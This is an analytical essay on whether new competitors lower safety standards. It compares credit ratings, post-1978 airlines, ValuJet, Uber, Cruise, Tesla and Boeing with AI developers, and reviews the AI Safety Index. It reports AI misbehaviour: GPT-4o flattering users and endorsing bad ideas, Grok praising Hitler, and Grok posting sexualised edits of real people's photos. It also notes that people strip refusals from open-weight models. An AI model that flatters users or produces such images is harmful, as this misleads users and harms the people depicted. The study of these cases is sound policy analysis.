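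### When a new competitor raises standards

S&P's entry into insurance ratings, where A.M. Best had been the only agency, had the opposite result. Becker and Milbourn cite a finding by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips that ratings became more informative when a second agency entered. In the version of their paper published in 2012, Doherty and colleagues report that S&P demanded more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and that the insurers that sought a second rating were the better ones within each A.M. Best grade.

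Standards do not always fall when the rated company pays for its rating, as these insurers did. A strong insurer loses business if a lenient agency gives weaker competitors the same grade, so it will pay for a stricter rating that sets it apart.

A strong company that issues bonds could benefit in the same way, but many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade. So a higher grade helps the issuer sell its bonds even if well-informed investors don't believe it.

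Egan-Jones, a small American agency, earns its money from investors instead of issuers. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company responded more to its credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Investors who pay for a rating lose money if it is too generous, so Egan-Jones had a reason to be accurate. Its ratings also made S&P's mistakes easier to spot.

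Becker and Milbourn cite similar benefits from competition among the analysts who recommend shares. Institutional investors pay these analysts indirectly and learn quickly whether a recommendation was good. By contrast, an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due.

| Market | Who pays | Does the payer expect to suffer from a lax judgment? | Effect of new competition |
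|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers | No | Incumbents and entrants laxer |
| Corporate bond ratings | Borrowing companies | No | Incumbents laxer |
| Subprime mortgages | Home buyers | Often not, although they may lose the house | Incumbents laxer |
| Insurer ratings | Insurers | Yes, if they are stronger than others with the same grade | Ratings more informative |
| Investor-paid bond ratings | Investors | Yes | Incumbent more responsive to risk |
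| Share recommendations | Investors, indirectly | Yes | Recommendations better |

New competition lowers standards when buyers gain from leniency and someone else suffers the harm. It can raise standards when buyers expect a lax judgment to hurt them and can tell which supplier is strict. What buyers expect at the time of purchase matters more than the eventual harm. For example, a home buyer may want a loan that later ruins them. This pattern fits six markets, but their results were already known, so it is a reasonable hypothesis to apply to AI, not an established law.

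### What people want from a chatbot

Chatbot users generally dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from the voting site Arena. Refusals on ethical grounds won far less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals because the model lacked the ability. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal.

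Part of this preference is for better service rather than for danger. A model that won't explain how to kill a computer process has made a mistake, and fixing it harms nobody. A developer can reduce such mistakes while still refusing dangerous requests, but this takes more work than loosening every restriction at once. Voting is also free, so the votes show what users like but not what they will pay for.

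Users may also prefer answers that are bad for them and for other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a model that took their side. People rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. The same answers made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, which also harms the other person in the conflict.

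OpenAI saw this preference in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o much more flattering. By the company's account, users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days after other users complained publicly that the model was endorsing bad ideas.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less flattering. After users protested, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The protesters were probably a small minority of users. In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though by then free users couldn't select it.

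In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many others. He promised to relax them and to allow erotica for age-verified adults, a change that OpenAI later postponed. His statement is weak evidence of what customers want, because a company that has decided to loosen its rules has an incentive to say that customers asked for it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and Pasch's analysis of votes don't rely on a company's account of what its customers want.

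### What businesses pay for

A business that relies on a model often suffers from its mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report worth about A$440,000, after a researcher found invented references in it. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. In *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly a third of respondents said inaccurate AI output had caused their organisation problems. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but this result is unlikely to help it sell more.

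It is harder to tell from business spending whether customers reward safety. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, which presents itself as especially careful, received 40 percent of what companies spent on access to language models, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI. But Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and it attributes much of the lead to how well Anthropic's models write code. The estimate doesn't show that anyone paid more for stronger safeguards.

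Even a business that values reliability has little reason to pay for every kind of safety. A bank wants a model that calculates correctly and doesn't leak its customers' data. If the same model helps a stranger design a weapon, the bank suffers no more than anyone else. By the condition above, competition for business customers should improve accuracy and data security but do much less to prevent misuse by others.

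Some large institutions want looser rules. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits, so it is unclear how much looser its terms were. But the department could reject Anthropic's terms because other suppliers had comparable models.

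### Which AI developers would loosen their rules

An entrant has an obvious opportunity when incumbents frustrate their users. When xAI introduced Grok in 2023, it advertised that the chatbot would answer questions most others rejected. Grok later became known for content incidents. Other entrants, such as Alibaba, can compete on price, so they need this strategy less than a new garage in New York does.

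Developers may also respond to rivals by serving different customers. Thanassoulis (2022) models competition between firms that can gain from misconduct and finds that even a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms specialise when new competitors enter. For example, one AI developer could sell permissive companion chatbots while another sells dependable tools to hospitals. The stricter developer would then lose few customers to the lenient one, although the lenient one's products could still harm third parties.

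Another lenient company changes little for the most determined users, because people already alter open-weight models to remove their refusals and publish the results for anyone to download. A new developer adds more danger if its permissive model is more capable than these altered models, since users then no longer have to choose between a capable model and a permissive one.

Customers can reward only the leniency they notice. Drivers learn immediately whether a car has passed its test, and chatbot users see a refusal just as quickly, but few customers know how long a developer tested a model before release. Their preferences therefore explain looser content rules better than they explain shortened tests. Customers of the company that wants eight more weeks to build a filter against break-ins would notice the late launch and any harmless request the filter blocked, but rarely an attack on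 somebody else that it had prevented.

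## Late entrants in airlines and self-driving cars

Airline passengers can't judge a plane's maintenance any better than chatbot users can judge safety testing, so they can't easily reward a careful airline. But crashes are public, and the United States has counted them for decades. In 1978, it stopped controlling airlines' routes and fares but kept its safety rules. Dozens of new airlines started up, so there is a long record of new and established airlines doing the same dangerous work.

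### New airlines after 1978

The most worrying figures come from *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which found that between 1979 and 1986, new jet airlines as a group had twelve times the death risk per flight of the trunk airlines, the large carriers that had dominated the regulated market. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) gives Barnett and Higgins's figures for a slightly broader group of incumbents. A passenger on a random flight had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying with an established airline and 1 in 870,000 with an entrant.

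That gap comes from three fatal crashes, one each by World Airways, Air Florida and Midwest Express. The other 16 entrants had no passenger deaths. The measure weights a crash by the share of passengers who died, and World's crash killed only two people, so nearly all the entrants' risk comes from the other two crashes. Without Air Florida's 1982 crash in Washington, the entrants' risk would have been about half as high, though still about seven times the incumbents'. World and Air Florida were also flying before deregulation. World had run charter flights for decades, and Air Florida had flown within Florida.

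Researchers who counted all accidents, including nonfatal ones, mostly found no significant difference between new and established airlines. Rose reviews three such studies. Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines and found no significant difference. Evans found that entrants had less than half the accident rate of comparable incumbents, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six measures, but the entrants had four times as many fatal accidents per departure.

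Entrants may have had about as many accidents as incumbents, but more serious ones. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused nearly four times as many accidents per departure among entrants, and Rose's own research found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, because the result depends on three crashes.

The next wave of entrants had a worse record. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers airlines in their first five years of operation between 1990 and 1994. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) covers a similar period.

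| Measure, per 100,000 departures | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, large airlines (GAO) | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Incidents, large airlines (GAO) | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| Enforcement actions, all airlines (GAO) | 14.9 | 7.3 |
| Accidents and incidents, jet airlines (Savage) | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The first row is the least reliable, because the new large airlines had only about four accidents. Incidents, which are less serious events such as engine malfunctions, are common enough to compare with more confidence. A few airlines account for much of the gap, since over 40 percent of the new ones had no enforcement action against them.

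GAO found that the incident rate of new large airlines more than tripled between their first and second years, to 12.5. Their first-year rate was therefore below 4.2, lower than the established airlines' average. Careless founders are probably not the whole explanation for the gap, because it would then exist from an airline's first day. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, suspected that fleets were growing faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain planes. The whole comparison includes only 34 incidents at new large airlines, so the pattern is only suggestive. None of these studies tests whether the gap widened when airlines faced more rivals, as the entrant effect predicts.

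### Thin profits and accidents

Deregulation could also have harmed safety by cutting the profits of every airline, old or new. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7 percent lower, at 3.2 accidents per million departures instead of 3.4.

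The link between profitability and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That counts against the idea that the link exists because good managers make airlines both safe and profitable. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Among the largest airlines, Rose found no clear effect of profit margin on accidents. This may be because large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, or because the FAA watches them more closely.

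Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates this. Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* (BYU News) reports that the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's results departed from its profit goal in either direction. Small savings can be enough for an airline just short of its goal to reach it, but not for one far below. The same reasoning applied to the laggard in the earlier race, which gained most from skipping tests when it was nearly level with its rival.

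### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with 2 planes and had about 50 by the spring of 1996. It charged about $59 to fly from Washington to Atlanta when major airlines typically charged $171, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). It kept fares low partly by hiring other companies for maintenance, and 31 outside shops worked on its 51 jets.

One of these was SabreTech in Miami. Its mechanics removed old oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they go off. The mechanics didn't install the safety caps that stop a generator from going off by accident. SabreTech then mislabelled the generators and packed them for shipment to Atlanta on a ValuJet passenger flight, although ValuJet's policy was to refuse hazardous cargo. On 11 May 1996 at least one generator went off in the cargo hold and started a fire.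 The plane crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff, killing all 110 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named three causes in *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997): SabreTech's handling of the generators, ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractor, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. ValuJet first inspected SabreTech in 1994, using a general checklist that mostly covered the building and technical capacity, and did not audit it in depth until three months before the crash. Neither company had trained SabreTech's staff to recognise or ship hazardous materials.

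The FAA's supervision had not kept up with ValuJet's growth. NTSB investigators found no significant FAA oversight of the airline's heavy maintenance, and they found the agency's staffing formula too inflexible for an airline growing that fast. An FAA manager called the growth "breathtaking" and said his office had passed along a request for more inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Savage cites an estimate that the FAA had already gone from four inspectors per airline in 1978 to one and a half in 1985, because the number of airlines rose while the number of inspectors fell. More competitors can therefore reduce safety even if no firm's incentives change, because the same inspectors have to cover more firms.

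ValuJet fits some explanations for careless entrants better than others. It grew very quickly and depended on contractors it barely supervised, but it was not short of money, having reported a profit of about $68 million for 1995. The crash was not only an entrant's failure, because incumbents were also flying planes without fire detection and extinguishing systems in such cargo holds. The NTSB had recommended these systems in 1988, and concluded after the crash that they would probably have prevented it. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the NTSB's staff had originally listed ValuJet's failings as contributing factors, and that the board made them a probable cause at its final meeting.

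### Riskier entrants in a safer market

Flying in the United States became much safer while these airlines were entering the market. According to Barnett and Higgins' figures in Rose's review, a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports that the worldwide rate fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–17.

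Both trends are possible because the entrants operated only about 5 percent of flights, a share implied by the three risk figures for 1979–86. Without them, the risk would have been 1 in 11.8 million instead of 1 in 7.4 million, so they offset a good part of the improvement but far from all of it. At the same level of risk, they would have had to operate about 30 percent of flights to cancel the improvement.

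Jet engines, better air traffic control and federal rules also made flying safer for everyone, regardless of deregulation. This makes the general effect hard to rule out, since incumbents might have improved even faster without new rivals. Rose found that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the 1955–77 trend. Savage, using data to 1996 and a trend starting in 1960, found that the accident rate stopped falling around 1980 and was well above the earlier trend. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling. Savage attributes the levelling-off mainly to a pause in safety technology advances.

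Savage also estimated how many deaths deregulation had caused. New jet airlines added about 1.3 deaths a year, airlines in financial trouble about 2.5, and small commuter airlines that replaced jets on some routes about 5 to 8. But cheaper fares led people to fly instead of drive, which saved 200 to 300 lives a year. These estimates are rough, but the difference is so large that even sizeable errors would not change the conclusion that entry made travel safer overall, although it made flying slightly more dangerous than it could have been.

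### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

Self-driving cars had no such history when companies began competing to develop them. Google started its project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Cruise followed in 2013 and Uber in 2015.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel. California required a testing permit, which 20 companies already had. Uber refused to apply, arguing that the rule did not cover cars that needed a person to monitor them. On the first day, one of its cars drove through a red light. Uber blamed the employee, but The New York Times later reported that internal documents showed the car had been driving itself. After a week the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber put them on a truck to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor welcomed the company.

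On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software repeatedly reclassified her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. A few months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one.

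The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the employee was looking at her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the lack of federal safety standards.

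One death is weak evidence of a company's overall risk. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, and American drivers cause about one death every 80 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a 4 percent chance of a fatal crash by then. The NTSB's findings about how Uber ran its tests are stronger evidence than the crash. Uber sold its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, in 2020.

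### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), came much closer to matching Waymo. By August 2023, both companies had permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding quickly, with plans for Phoenix, Austin, Houston and other cities, even though San Francisco officials had complained for months that driverless cars were blocking fire engines.

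On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They showed regulators video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had withheld information. A law firm hired by Cruise found no proof of intentional deception but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM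 stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo worked on its cars for eleven years before opening a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It didn't open its San Francisco service to everyone until 2024. By its own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo chose the comparison, but it publishes the underlying data, and outsiders can check its crash reports against those it must file with the federal government. Expansion has also caused problems for Waymo, which recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

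Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, years after Waymo and Cruise, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. It began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. By the middle of that month it had reported 14 crashes to the federal regulator, probably in less than a million miles. Most were minor, and Waymo also reports many minor crashes, often ones in which another driver hit a stationary car. But Tesla asked the regulator to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders could not tell how many were its cars' fault.

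Tesla has a longer record with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver and went on general sale in 2015. The federal regulator linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

### Entry order, distance from the leader and culture

| Company | Start | Position when its main failures occurred | Main failures |
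|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | Leader | Passing stopped school buses |
| Cruise | 2013 | Close second | Dragging a pedestrian, then giving regulators an incomplete account |
| Uber | 2015 | Far behind | Testing without a permit, then a death in a poorly supervised test |
| Tesla | 2015 (Autopilot) | Early in driver assistance, late in robotaxis | Letting Autopilot drivers stop paying attention |

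Entry order does not explain these differences well, although the first company has the best record and Uber, which started six years later, has one of the worst. Twenty companies had obtained the permit that Uber refused to get, and many of them were as new to the field as Uber. The deaths involving Tesla's cars came in driver assistance, where Tesla was an early entrant, not in the robotaxi market it joined late.

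Distance from the leader explains Cruise's behavior better than Uber's. Cruise was competing directly with Waymo, while Uber was so far behind that gaining or losing a few weeks would not have mattered. In March 2018 The New York Times reported that Uber's cars struggled to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a person intervening, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that could not account for such a large gap. The newspaper also reported that Uber's staff were under pressure to prepare a demonstration for their new chief executive, so an internal deadline may have mattered more than anything Waymo did that month.

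The rivalry still mattered to Uber, though less directly. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive in 2016, said that Uber's existing business would not survive if another company got to self-driving taxis first. Like Google after ChatGPT, Uber had a reason to hurry because it had a valuable business to protect.

The investigators' own explanation was culture. This is partly circular, because people look for a bad culture after an accident and rarely investigate a company that has been lucky. Evidence from before the accident is more convincing, and there is plenty about Uber. It refused to get a permit 15 months before Herzberg's death. Its ride-hailing business had already used a software tool, Greyball, to avoid officials who were trying to catch illegal rides. Anthony Levandowski, who headed its self-driving project during the San Francisco dispute, had come from Google. The New Yorker reported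 in 2018 that he had once altered the software of Google's cars so he could take them on routes the company had ruled out.

Uber therefore looks like a case of selection, in which a company and a manager with a history of ignoring rules brought that habit to a new industry. At Cruise, close competition and fast growth are the more likely causes, though there is less evidence about how the company behaved before it had a close rival. A lack of money explains neither case, since GM and Uber's investors put in billions. Four companies are too few to show precisely how much each explanation matters.

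### Boeing and the A320neo

In 2010, Boeing was 94 years old and dominated its market with a single rival, Airbus. That December, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-distance jet with engines that used about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for years, prepared a large order from Airbus. In the summer of 2011, Boeing decided instead to build the 737 MAX, a version of its 1960s-designed 737 with new engines.

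The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken its customers time and money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and two Boeing pilots misled the agency about how the software worked.

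Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both flights crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the plane worldwide. In 2020 a U.S. House committee found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to put safety at risk. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, mostly as compensation to airlines.

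Boeing was the earlier entrant, so by entry order it should have been the careful firm. It was also rich and had more future profit to lose from a crash than almost any other manufacturer. It still had only one competitor, but that competitor had moved ahead and was about to take an important customer. Boeing's behavior therefore fits the general effect if crowding means how close competitors are rather than how many there are. Competition may not be the only cause, because critics inside and outside Boeing say it had been putting cost ahead of engineering since its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas.

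The shortcut also pleased airlines, Boeing's direct customers. They wanted a plane that needed little pilot retraining, and few could have known what Boeing had left out of the manual to keep retraining short.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about growth carries over best to AI because it doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft. ValuJet added planes faster than it could supervise the people repairing them, and new airlines' incident rates rose in their second year. An AI developer can go from thousands of users to millions in weeks, so its staff for monitoring misuse could fall behind even sooner. The Boeing case also carries over, since a leading AI developer can lose an important customer to a close rival as quickly as Boeing could.

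Airline entrants' fairly good record on total accidents is a poor guide to how safe new AI developers will be, because the airlines all had licences. An airline must satisfy the government about its managers, finances, planes and manuals before its first flight, and the FAA can ground it later, as when ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months in 1996. Most AI developers need no licence to release a model. In this respect they are closer to Uber in Arizona than to a new airline, and entrants without a licence could have considerably worse safety records than the airlines that were studied.

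Pressure from customers alone might not replace the licence. Airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to avoid a careless firm, because they could die in a crash. Yet Rose's review found that an airline's shares fell by only about 1.3 percent on the first trading day after a fatal accident, and that any loss of passengers mostly ended within two months. The response may be even weaker when an AI model harms people its users don't know.

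Only some of the benefits of aviation accident investigation extend to AI. The NTSB can demand evidence, and its findings reach every company in the industry. After the ValuJet crash, the FAA required fire detection and suppression in cargo holds that had lacked them, so an entrant's failure made incumbents' planes safer. The European Union and California now require large AI developers to report serious incidents, but the Cruise case showed that a company reporting on itself decides what to mention. An AI failure may also leave no obvious evidence. For example, the victim of a convincing fraud may never learn that a criminal used a model to write it.

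AI differs most from airlines and self-driving cars in how far the harm can spread. A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and a state can take a fleet of robotaxis off its roads in a day. Risky airlines with 5 percent of flights could therefore add only a limited number of deaths. An AI entrant's small share of users similarly limits everyday harms, such as bad medical advice. But a small share does not limit the damage if a single user can cause a disaster with the model, and regulators cannot take an open-weight model out of use.

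## What AI entrants have done, compared with incumbents

No agency counts AI developers' accidents the way governments count plane crashes, so a comparison of entrants and incumbents has to start with the precautions they publish. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers.

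### Nine developers on the same measures

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety" (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people). Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

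The table shows the results and each developer's date of entry, which again comes from Epoch AI's scores. The testing columns refer to the model the experts looked at, such as Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and Grok 4.1 for xAI.

| Developer | Entry | Safety framework | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testing before release | Grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | UK government institute | C+ (2.66) |
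| OpenAI | Incumbent | Yes | Yes | US and UK government bodies, private testers | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | Yes | Yes | Private testers | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Incumbent | Yes | Yes | Private testers | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | September 2025 | No | No | None | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | September 2023 | No | No | None reported | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | December 2024 | Yes | In part | None reported | F (0.65) |
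| DeepSeek | May 2024 | No | No | None reported | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | September 2023 | No | No | None reported | F (0.33) |

The three incumbents average 1.87 and the six entrants average 0.98, but the entrants' scores vary widely. Anthropic, one of the entrants, has the best score of all nine developers, and the other five entrants average 0.64. Among those five, the date of entry doesn't predict the score. Z.ai entered last and has the highest score, and Mistral was one of the first to enter and has the lowest.

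The letter grades also make some differences look larger than they are. xAI missed a D− by 0.05, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another.

Even the developers with the best grades left large gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine ran a controlled experiment on whether the graded model helps people cause harm, and none reported that an independent expert had checked its safety evaluations. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many of its employees were already using the model. Meta's finished before its model was in similar use, but one of them was Scale AI, which is almost half owned by Meta.

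Anthropic and Z.ai have used the same benchmark, CyberGym, for different purposes. CyberGym measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic included it in its tests of how much Claude Opus 4.7 could help an attacker. Z.ai published GLM-5's score of 43.2 percent as a measure of performance, without discussing risk.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly.

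The institute also sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and all five scored higher than every company that didn't. The five average 1.83 and the other four 0.58. This doesn't show that answering raises a grade, because careful companies may be more willing to answer. But it means the index can't separate how careful a company is from how open it is.

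The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given less weight to existential safety, which six of the nine companies failed, but that would hardly change the order. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five areas gives the same ranking, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which were almost tied, swap places.

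Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one that covers whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which no open-weight developer can fully do. But it is a poor excuse for Mistral's lack of a safety framework, because Meta published one in February 2025, when it was the best-known open-weight developer in the United States.

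### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the entrant with the most public failures. In May 2024 it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions.

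Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the launch. They worked for rivals, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The episode therefore shows that xAI did not publish its tests on time, but it is weaker evidence of how well the company tested. xAI published both the card and the final framework on 20 August.

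Incumbents have also published late or not at all, as these releases from 2025 show.

| Release | Developer | Launch | Time until a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January | About eight months |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February | About three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | No report |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | Six weeks |
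| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November | None, published at launch |

Google described its March launch as experimental. OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Each explanation is plausible, but together they show how easily a company can decide that a promise doesn't apply to a particular launch.

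Of the reports that eventually appeared, the two entrants' took the longest, but OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1. These cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, so they can't show how often each group is late. xAI's improvement between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 shows that a newcomer can adopt an industry practice within months, though publishing a report is easier than doing the work behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Grok 4.1 card reported more deception and manipulation than in the previous model, assigned no level of risk, and left out any test of whether the model could speed up AI research.

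### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images.

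Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a separate study by the research group AI Forensics, which examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year. In just over half of the images, people wore very little clothing. About 2 percent seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger, based on age estimates by Google's Gemini. A picture of someone in a swimsuit isn't always abuse, so the study is a better measure of how people were using Grok than of the number of victims.

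xAI limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026 and promised a few days later to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then. The promise did not end the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), which reported in June that the service still hosted explicit generated images.

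Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service and whether it removed illegal images quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

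The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Vergnolle reports that the Commission had not reached a decision by early December and that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok.

xAI had advertised since 2023, when it had hardly any customers to lose, that Grok would answer questions other AI systems refused. That suggests selection, or at least a deliberate choice of which customers to pursue, is a more natural explanation for this case than pressure from rivals.

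Incumbents' filters also failed. Wired reported in December 2025 that users were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Grok differed in that anyone could make the request underneath a stranger's photograph on X, where thousands of people might see the reply. X was an established social network, so part of the danger came from the entrant's connection with an older business.

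### DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral

The other low-scoring entrants have had fewer public scandals, and their documents mostly leave out the risks that incumbents' frameworks cover. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a detailed paper on how it trained the model, but no safety evaluation. It added one when the journal Nature published the work in September. DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o, and safer with a separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. People who download the model don't have to use the filter. For V4, which DeepSeek released in 2026, the index lists no tests for dangerous abilities.

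Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge but has not published a safety framework. It is the most open of the three Chinese companies in the index, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release. Experts credited it for having a dedicated safety team but criticised it for leaving extreme risks to the government.

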